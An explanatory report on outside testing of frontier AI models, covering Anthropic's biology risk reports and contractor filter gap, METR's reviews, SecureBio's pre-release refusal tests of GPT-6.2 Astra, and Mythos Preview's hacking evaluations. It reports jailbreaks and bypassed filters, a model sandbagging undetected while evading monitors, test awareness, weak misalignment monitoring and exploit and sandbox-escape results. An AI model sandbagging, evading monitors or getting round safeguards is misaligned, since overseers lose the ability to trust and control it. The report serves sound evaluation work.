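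The increase from 8.4 to 15 days suggests real progress, if the graders judged both models' work in the same way. The 15 days are not comparable with the 72.5 that graders estimated in June, because that was a different task. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's verdict more directly. However, the teams reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model. Some of the plans might have been better if the tools had worked properly.

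Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 is not CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear how much higher the numbers would have needed to be to cross the threshold. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides that the improvement is not enough to cross it. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch the change in advance.

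The objection is fair, and Anthropic's April report shows how to meet it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said in advance that it would see a meaningful sign of CB-2 if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model the top rating of 4. It also said that a single plan would count as notable if graders considered it credible and substantially better because of the model, and if it clearly went beyond what earlier models had produced. Neither result occurred. Anthropic did not repeat these rules in its June or September report, although the first rule would have supported its verdict, since by September no expert had given any model a 4.

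Anthropic could publish a fixed rule for each exercise and explain any decision to depart from it. For example, it could say what feasibility score would worry it, given that the highest so far is 3 out of 10. A rule for expert ratings would not be enough to judge the risk on its own, because experts can be wrong and a model might replace specialists in one field long before a third of a mixed panel noticed.

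### Contracted testers and independent assessors

The September reviewers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks. For some other risks, such as automated AI research, it had given outsiders an early version of the model to test. The biology sections did describe contributions from several outside organisations. Deloitte assembled a panel for Mythos 5, SecureBio helped build the virology tests, Dyno graded the RNA designs, and Frontier Design Group worked on the crop exercise.

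These organisations ran tests, and Anthropic decided which of their results to publish and what the results meant for the threshold. The outside testers' work improves the evidence, because a Deloitte specialist or a Dyno grader has less reason than an Anthropic employee to want a particular answer. But the public has only Anthropic's summary of that work, which covers Deloitte's findings on Mythos 5 in a few sentences. If Deloitte's panel had disagreed with the verdict on CB-2, readers would know only if Anthropic had chosen to tell them.

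An independent assessor examines the evidence behind the company's verdict, including what the company can't safely publish, asks questions about it, and publishes its own conclusion. For Mythos 5.1, an assessor could have read the comments of the chemist who gave the model a score of 0, compared the helpful-only version with the final one, and said whether it would have reached the same verdict, without repeating any of the exercises.

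Governments may have played part of this role in private. In April, Anthropic wrote that it had given Mythos Preview to outside groups, among them government organisations, for testing in areas including biological and chemical weapons. It took their results into account but published none of them in its section on those weapons.

Outsiders can't fill the gap from the published report alone. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results across the June report, partly because these depend on Anthropic's own test set-ups and large computing budgets. Simula found similar practices across the industry and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

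Anthropic's biology judgments are even harder for outsiders to check, because they depend on how the company weighed the opinions of a few experts. The September reviewers therefore asked for an independent assessment with every major release, and pointed to SecureBio's earlier assessment of an Anthropic risk report.

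## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Independent assessors can examine the detailed argument in Anthropic's risk reports. The company published the first report under its current policy in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological misuse had been off for a large group of contractors for about eleven months, and it revised its February conclusion as a result.

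### The February argument

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low with substantial uncertainty. It gave the same ratings for the risk its own models added and for the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

The chapter on known weapons is about individuals and small groups. Anthropic concentrated on biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because comparable damage with chemicals would probably take many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to intervene. It divided its models into two groups. The weaker ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4, had only basic protections, and Anthropic argued that they would be of little use to an attacker even without them. The stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, might already be able to give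 novices significant help, so the case for low risk depended on their safeguards.

Anthropic reasoned that making a biological weapon takes months, so a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. To get those answers past the filters, the novice would need a jailbreak that worked on almost any question in the field without making the answers worse. Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak that had been publicly available since it introduced the filters in May 2025. It was paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than a hundred took part in an average month. It had fixed all but the latest of the jailbreaks that they and other outside testers found, though more slowly than it had hoped. It considered other routes less likely, such as stealing the model's weights or taking over the account of a customer exempt from the filters.

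The assumption about time matters because even a short-lived jailbreak would be dangerous if a novice could get a usable plan in one session and then work alone. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it would have less confidence in its safeguards in that case.

Anthropic's evidence about what the models could do was partly out of date. The planning trial and Deloitte's red-teaming dated from Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had not repeated them for Opus 4.6. It saved such expensive trials for weaker models, for which it still had to decide the level of protection. That was a reasonable use of money, but it made the argument rely even more on the safeguards.

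The chapter on new weapons relied instead on evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic had not extended its filters to cover these uses, partly because broader filters could hold back useful biology research. The model scored 0.60 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.14 for people with doctorates, and passed the upper threshold on three of six computing tasks. But biologists still made critical errors when they wrote a virology protocol with a model's help, and red-teamers found few original ideas. Anthropic treated these results as general indications because it had not yet worked out in detail what kinds of help would matter most.

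The February report lists an average of 5.6 critical failures for the protocol exercise under Opus 4.6, but in April Anthropic gave 5.6 as the figure for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, so one of the numbers appears to be wrong. Both figures are far above Anthropic's limit of 1.8, so the conclusion is the same either way. A reviewer with the original results could have checked which figure was correct before publication.

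### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses contractors, hired through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on any of the contractors' conversations. About 50,000 people had access without these filters and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning.

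Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted them, but many had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors.

Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low.

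In its February report, Anthropic listed the people who could use its stronger models without filters: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. It left out the contractors, who outnumbered the life sciences users by about five to one. Anthropic also described regularly sending the same test prompts through Amazon's, Google's and its own systems to confirm that the filters blocked the same content on each. This check evidently missed the contractors' conversations.

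Anthropic addressed this kind of failure in a footnote to the February report. It considered a period with the filters down worse than one with a publicly available jailbreak, and it expected filter outages to be rare. When Anthropic published the report, the filters had been off for the contractors for about nine months.

### The search for misuse

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had typed during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations.

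They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes a novice would need help over many weeks.

The search is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, but much less so about the attacker in Anthropic's own footnote, who gets hired as a red-teamer. That person's questions would be among the 378 conversations, and staff read only 30 of those. If one of the 378 came from such an attacker, a random sample of 30 would miss it about 92% of the time. Reading them all would have been a small job compared with searching 133 million exchanges, although a real attacker might be hard to tell from a contractor doing the work properly. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 noticing harmful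 requests, so the model's miss rate matters more than the number it flagged.

A second incident involved the same vendors. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

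Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, since outsiders were unlikely to discover the filter gap on their own. The company gave the gap's size and cause, and included the unflattering detail about vendors. It also wrote that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and that it hoped other developers would check their own systems. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was at first sceptical of these reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He shares the worry about similar gaps, and suspects that anyone who claims to have beaten the filters may have reached the models through a route where no filter was running.

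### Why testing the filters did not reveal the gap

Outsiders had tested Anthropic's filters heavily by then. Hackers tried to beat them for bounties, and the UK AI Security Institute looked for jailbreaks. Mowshowitz read the August report as showing that the institute was much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. All this work measured how hard the filters were to beat where they were turned on. The bounty hunters used special access that Anthropic had set up for the purpose, so they could not have noticed that the filters were off for someone else.

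The February argument also depended on the filters running for everyone outside a small, vetted group. This was a claim about Anthropic's systems, so no test of a model's biology skills could have disproved it. A reviewer could have asked for a list of every group with access to the stronger models and evidence that the filters worked for each one. That might have exposed the gap, but Anthropic's staff had overlooked the contractors too and could have left them off the list in good faith.

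System records would have been harder to misread. A count of blocked requests on each platform would have shown none from the contractors, even though some of them were supposed to ask dangerous questions. Reviewers therefore need to be able to request logs and checks of the live systems as well as documents.

METR tested a different safeguard hands-on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security content, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff and AI agents use its models. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

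A reviewer can also examine reasoning that has little to do with test scores. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the danger of new weapons in three steps in August. It put the chance that a given group would try to make one at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt would produce something much worse than COVID-19 at 1 to 10%, and the chance that somebody would then use it, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20% per decade. It treated an overall risk of 1 in 50 per decade as the high end and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the same range if there are about ten such groups.

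Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, particularly for large states and for accidental release. He also objects that Anthropic calls an attempt unlikely while accepting that secret weapons programmes probably exist. The February report cited what it called credible evidence of such programmes, so a reviewer could reasonably ask how that fits with a chance of 1 to 10%. Historians of weapons programmes could help answer that question, which testing Claude on virology can't address.

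A reviewer who judges a model's abilities only from the company's results inherits any weakness in how it ran the tests. If Anthropic gave a model too little time or poor tools, the file may contain signs of this, but someone has to run the test again to find out what the model can do.

### METR's reviews of other chapters

METR's reviews concern other dangers, but they show that close reading can find weaknesses in a risk report. In May 2026 METR published its review of the February chapter on automated research, which covers the risk that AI could take over research and development and speed it up dangerously. METR concluded that the chapter did not adequately support Anthropic's rating of this risk as very low.

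The evidence included a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the chapter, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The review found errors that no model test would have revealed, but METR needed model tests to decide whether the conclusion was still right.

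In October, METR reviewed the August chapter on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's rating of "low" was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

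Someone who read only the public chapter would have been too confident in the monitoring, and only someone who had seen the withheld examples could say so. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers private evidence, although readers still have to trust METR's description of those examples.

### SecureBio and the choice of reviewer

SecureBio is well qualified to review Anthropic's risk reports but not entirely detached. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 cited its assessment of one such report as an example to follow. Anthropic consulted SecureBio on the February threat models and used its tests in both biology chapters, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the creative biology questions. SecureBio's staff know better than most what a score on those tests can support, but they also have more reason than a stranger to think the tests measure the right things. Anthropic could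 pair SecureBio with a second reviewer who had no part in the tests, though probably few people know both the biology and how to test AI models.

So far the choice has mostly been up to Anthropic. The company asked METR to review its 2025 pilot risk report, which covered only sabotage by a model, and published METR's review alongside it. On 29 April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. This arrangement makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but the Trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report by the time it was published.

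The company also describes its commitment in two different ways. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic says it will "aim to" have outsiders review its risk reports, and it requires a review only in certain circumstances. On its transparency page that month, Anthropic (2026) described the reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", without these qualifications. A reader of that page could easily assume that outsiders check every chapter of every report.

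### Redactions and the right to publish

Anthropic removed passages throughout the February chapter on known weapons, including the entire description of one safeguard and of one of the eight routes by which an attacker might get help from a model. It also cut details of how it vets exempt customers and how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of answers. It usually gave public safety as the reason. This is believable, since a list of untested routes past the filters would be useful to an attacker. But readers can't judge whether the safeguards cover the missing route without knowing what it is.

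The August report has similar gaps. Anthropic lists ten measures that protect its model weights and withholds caveats on six of them without saying which six. It also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. In it, the model wrote that Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that was unusually informative about model alignment, when it could have described the incident more generally. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. A company's own model cannot replace an independent reviewer, but an outsider with the same access could make the same complaint and insist that the public version at least mention the incident.

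Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers see an unredacted or lightly redacted report and may publish their criticism. They can therefore tell readers whether a redaction hides anything important, such as information that would change the conclusion, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

METR released two versions of its May review. The first covers the chapter as METR originally received it, and the second takes account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommends the first. If it had published only the second, readers would have seen a better chapter and a milder review, and would not have learned how weak the evidence was when Anthropic first called the risk very low.

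## SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release

In autumn 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release, when OpenAI could still fix problems that the tests found. Outsiders can affect a release more directly this way than by reviewing risk reports the company has already written, as METR did for Anthropic. SecureBio found that an early version, with its filters switched off, almost never refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that always refused such requests.

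### Five weeks from access to publication

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions that were candidates for release. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The public summary followed on 2 December, with a link to the full technical report.

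The early findings were probably more useful than the final report. If SecureBio had held all its findings until 13 November, OpenAI would have had four days, including a weekend, to change the model and have it retested. OpenAI would probably have had to delay the release or go ahead with a known weakness.

SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report, which is long by recent standards. In April, it had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for only a week. But 18 days is too short for a trial with human participants like Active Site's, which needed eight weeks in the laboratory. It suits tests that a computer can run and score, which made up most of SecureBio's assessment. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model to see how much dangerous knowledge it had and how readily it would share it. More time would have helped most with that part, because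 a manual search for unexpected problems can't be sped up the way a benchmark can.

### Why the testers needed several versions

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that could aid biological misuse, and it uses classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio received versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different combinations of these safeguards.

One version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither kind of biological safeguard. OpenAI has not released it. Like a helpful-only model, it shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do without those safeguards.

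Other versions had the classifiers switched off but kept the trained refusals. They show whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio also tested three versions with full production safeguards, which show what an ordinary customer could get.

SecureBio couldn't have answered all of these questions by testing only one version. If the filter in a production version blocks a request, testers can't tell whether the model would have refused on its own. They can't learn this from the railfree version either, because it lacks the refusals that SecureBio wanted to test.

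### What the model could do

The first version with classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory questions that SecureBio helped build. The expert baseline was 21.6%. The model also scored about 61% on a new edition that is harder to solve through shortcuts, which suggests that it did not rely much on shortcuts in the original.

These scores are "refusal-corrected", meaning that SecureBio left out the questions the model refused to answer. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 20 and answers 49 of the other 80 correctly. Its raw score is 49%, but its refusal-corrected score is 61%. The correction prevents refusals from counting as ignorance, but it could inflate the score of a model that refused mostly questions it would have got wrong. This seems to have mattered little here, because all four versions in SecureBio's chart scored between about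 59% and 62%. The scores don't show how much help a customer could get, because production safeguards would block some of the answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on both editions of the virology test. It also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on a molecular biology test and a test of highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model was still very capable but had not made a distinct leap in biology.

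An outside tester can also compare models from different companies more reliably than the companies can, because companies may run different versions of a test. Anthropic, for example, updated its virology test between reports. SecureBio scores every company's models itself, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are level at the top of its chart.

SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks to do as an agent. In one, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, and in some cases beat the published results. This skill is useful to researchers, but it also means that developers who publish a paper can rely less on keeping the tool itself private to limit who has it.

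### The missing refusals

The most important finding came from a test of whether an agent can get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Such scores don't mean an attack would work in practice. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, about an earlier OpenAI model, noted that an approach the model had found would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. But the scores are high enough that it matters whether the model refuses to help.

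The early version with classifiers off nearly always did:

| Version | Requests refused in the screening test |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra before release, classifiers off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, railfree | 0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, full production safeguards | 100% |

The 2.1% figure slightly overstates how dangerous the early version was, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless before helping. SecureBio accepted that this can reduce the direct risk, but warned that the help might still be useful for the original purpose.

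No ordinary customer would have received this help, because the production versions blocked every request throughout the assessment. But the classifiers did all the blocking, so a test of the finished product would not have shown that the model itself had almost stopped refusing.

The trained refusals matter because classifiers sometimes fail or are absent. SecureBio points out that an attacker may bypass the classifiers with a jailbreak, and that a company may switch them off for trusted customers. They can also be off by mistake, as they were for Anthropic's contractors for eleven months. In any of these cases, a model that refuses only 2.1% of requests offers almost no protection of its own.

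After SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test, with the classifiers still off. This is unusually clear evidence that outside testing changed a model, because SecureBio ran the same test before and after reporting the problem.

But the second result is weaker evidence about refusals in general, because by then OpenAI knew which kind of request the model had failed to refuse. OpenAI may have fixed the model's refusals across biology or only on that subject, and either could produce a perfect score on the same test. A stronger check would use related requests that OpenAI had not been told about.

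SecureBio also ran BioTIER, its broader refusal test, on GPT-6.2 Astra. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the test's 542 prompts, which specialists with doctorates wrote. They cover topics that SecureBio thinks companies should restrict, riskier research that should be open to verified scientists, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. The ordinary biology prompts matter after a fix like this one because the easiest way to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often is to make it refuse all requests more often.

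Refusals can also change after release. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so it now repeats BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers. Most results barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore describe the versions it tested in October and November, and only repeated tests can show whether the public model still behaves that way.

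### OpenAI's own biology rating

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that both models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI did not rate either model Critical, the next level up, in this category, but it rated both Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI had already treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The harder question for GPT-6.2 was therefore whether it had reached the next level, Critical.

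The two assessments of the model's ability agree fairly well. SecureBio found no leap in biology, and Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's results as a slight decline on the tests for High and a small net gain on the tests for Critical. SecureBio's scores are compatible with a High rating but can't confirm it, because none of its tests measured how much the model helps novices.

OpenAI's report adds evidence about more advanced work. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) highlights several tests that he had not seen before. One asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and it uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. Another asks the model to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and OpenAI grades each method's novelty separately from its accuracy. Tests of originality are useful because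 Anthropic based its case that Mythos 5 was below its higher threshold partly on the model's lack of original ideas. However, OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory.

In a third test, by the outside group Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project that used harmless organisms and would take several weeks in reality. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once it had started. OpenAI says it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for a worrying result. Until it sets one, readers can't tell how a high score would affect the biology rating. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so the test is more relevant to what a well-funded organisation could do than to what a novice could do alone.

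OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether the railfree model would come up with new biological threats. They concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experts had instructions to use short, open-ended prompts, like an attacker without specialised knowledge looking for ideas. Skilled biologists who steered the model towards promising ideas and corrected its mistakes might get more out of it. The result is better evidence about amateurs than about expert teams, and it rests on the judgement of two people.

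Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he is not confident. He would worry more if OpenAI were not already treating the model as Critical for cybersecurity, since that also gives some protection against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had already tightened internal access to Astra models and encrypted stored copies, which makes the models harder to steal. To keep customers from getting the released model's help with a weapon, OpenAI still depends on its biological classifiers and trained refusals.

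SecureBio's main contribution was to test the model's refusals separately from its capabilities. OpenAI's High rating describes what the model can do, so it would have been the same whether the model refused 2.1% of dangerous requests or all of them. But OpenAI's framework also requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a High model, and SecureBio's finding is directly relevant to that requirement.

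According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, OpenAI says it also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. This may be connected with SecureBio's finding, but the problems are different, because a jailbreak gets past a refusal and the early version mostly did not refuse in the first place.

The setback is surprising because OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based that claim partly on tests, including biology prompts, of the model without its production safeguards. Less than two months later, an early version of the next model no longer refused requests that GPT-6 Astra had refused in SecureBio's test. Safeguards may not carry over from one model to the next, even in a modest update.

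### Judging the case by the four questions

SecureBio describes its tests well. Even the short public summary lists the benchmarks and which safeguards were active. For the virology test, it gives the expert baseline and the minimum number of runs behind each score, which is ten. OpenAI kept the pandemic experts' specific findings private with good reason, since publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

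SecureBio could draw out the model's full ability because it had a version without guardrails. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. This division of work is sensible because OpenAI knows the model best but has an interest in the result.

The main doubt about elicitation is whether the model sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately underperformed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In earlier tests, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. Mowshowitz therefore worries about sandbagging in the biology results. The mixed scores don't look much like sandbagging, since a model deliberately underperforming in biology would probably not have topped the virology chart. But the scores can't rule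 out sandbagging on particular tasks.

The conclusions mostly follow from the results. SecureBio claims only that the model remained highly capable but showed no clear leap in capability, and that the updated version refused the requests in one test. OpenAI's High rating is also easy to defend because it leads to more safeguards. The decision that the model is below Critical is weaker. The pandemic experts supported it, but they did not test what a skilled team could achieve.

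The assessment also gives little information about GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for everyday work. OpenAI gave Sol the same biology rating as Astra. Testing Astra doesn't show how readily Sol refuses, and Sol may well have more users.

SecureBio is a separate organisation and published its summary under its own name, but this is limited evidence of its freedom to publish. OpenAI had already fixed the problem when the summary appeared, and a company has little reason to object to an account that shows it responding quickly and well. A published report of a serious weakness that the company had declined to fix would be stronger evidence. The summary also appeared 15 days after the release, so people who started using the model on 17 November had to rely on OpenAI's account at first. A short delay can be justified if publishing sooner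 would expose an unfixed weakness, but SecureBio had confirmed this fix before the release.

A fee from the developer doesn't necessarily bias a tester, but it is a bigger concern if the developer can withhold it over an unwelcome result or choose a friendlier tester next time. It is reasonable for the developer to have a right to check a draft for dangerous details, but letting it remove criticism would undermine the assessment. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio commits every assessment to rules that build on AEF-1, a standard for independent testing. Its full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the work against that standard, and a reader looking for the payment and contract terms could start there.

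## How hacking ability was tested in Claude Mythos Preview

SecureBio could test how well GPT-6.2 Astra answered biology questions, but not whether its answers would work in a laboratory. Claims about hacking are easier to check because a second tester can try to reproduce the result on the same software. The most thoroughly documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 mainly because of its hacking ability.

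Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports about 50 partners by May. Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company relied on its own judgement of the results.

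### Tests the model had outgrown

Mythos Preview saturated the kind of capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic mainly relied on in 2025. Anthropic gave it 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set, and it solved each one in all ten attempts.

CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built on real open-source software, left slightly more room for models to improve their scores. The model gets a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 67%. But the model may have seen some of these flaws in its training data, and reproducing a flaw is much easier than using it in an attack.

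Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs and that people often confuse when discussing the model. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software, and exploit development is working out how to use a known weakness to make the software do something its owner has not allowed.

Exploit development worried Anthropic most. It tested this skill on an old version of a web browser, using flaws the developer had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Almost every success used the same two flaws, so the figure measures how reliably the model could exploit a useful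 flaw rather than how many it found. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences, so a success would not have been enough to take over a user's computer.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. University researchers published two harder ones within weeks. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program through 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did this under the same conditions, though one did so twice with a proprietary set of tools. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had supported both projects and ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's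 developers verified its results. The scores support the April decision, although they came too late to inform it.

### Searching real software

Claude Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, so Anthropic also had it look for flaws that nobody had reported. The model can't have memorised these flaws from its training data, and developers can fix the ones it finds.

In one comparison, Carlini and colleagues ran models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale of one to five. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten fully updated targets.

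Anthropic searched one project a thousand times, at a total cost of just under $20,000, and got several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the total is a better guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning. This suggests that the model could help non-experts a great deal, but the anecdote has no comparison group and doesn't show how often such requests failed. The UK AI Security Institute had commissioned a randomised trial with a comparison group, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted security challenges with or without AI. It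 ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much this model helps.

### How people checked the findings

At the launch, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical. Anthropic could not describe most of them because more than 99% were still unfixed. As evidence, it reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and had agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and come within one level in 98%.

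Later reviews were less favourable. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, found that 90.6% of the flaws were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic sent the most serious findings to reviewers first, so the 198 reports in April were not a random sample.

The software's maintainers gave even lower ratings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Maintainers usually know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though some may play down flaws in their own work. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's public dashboard counted 421 fixed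 flaws while its detailed public ledger listed 202.

By 2 November, all of Anthropic's Claude models together had found 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed that 94.2% of those were real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some without outside review, and had fixed 629 of the flaws.

These firms had still not reviewed about 83% of the candidates. The figure was about 92% in late May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The unreviewed findings may not be as reliable as the reviewed ones, because Anthropic gives priority to the more serious findings. The confirmed findings also include previously reported flaws and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, but fixes take time.

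### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills in a complete attack. An outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tested an early version of Mythos Preview on its private ranges, which contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges from start to finish. The range involved an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 10 hours or more.

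The model failed on another range, which simulated industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. Anthropic reasonably concluded from these results that the model could carry out a whole attack on a small, poorly defended company network.

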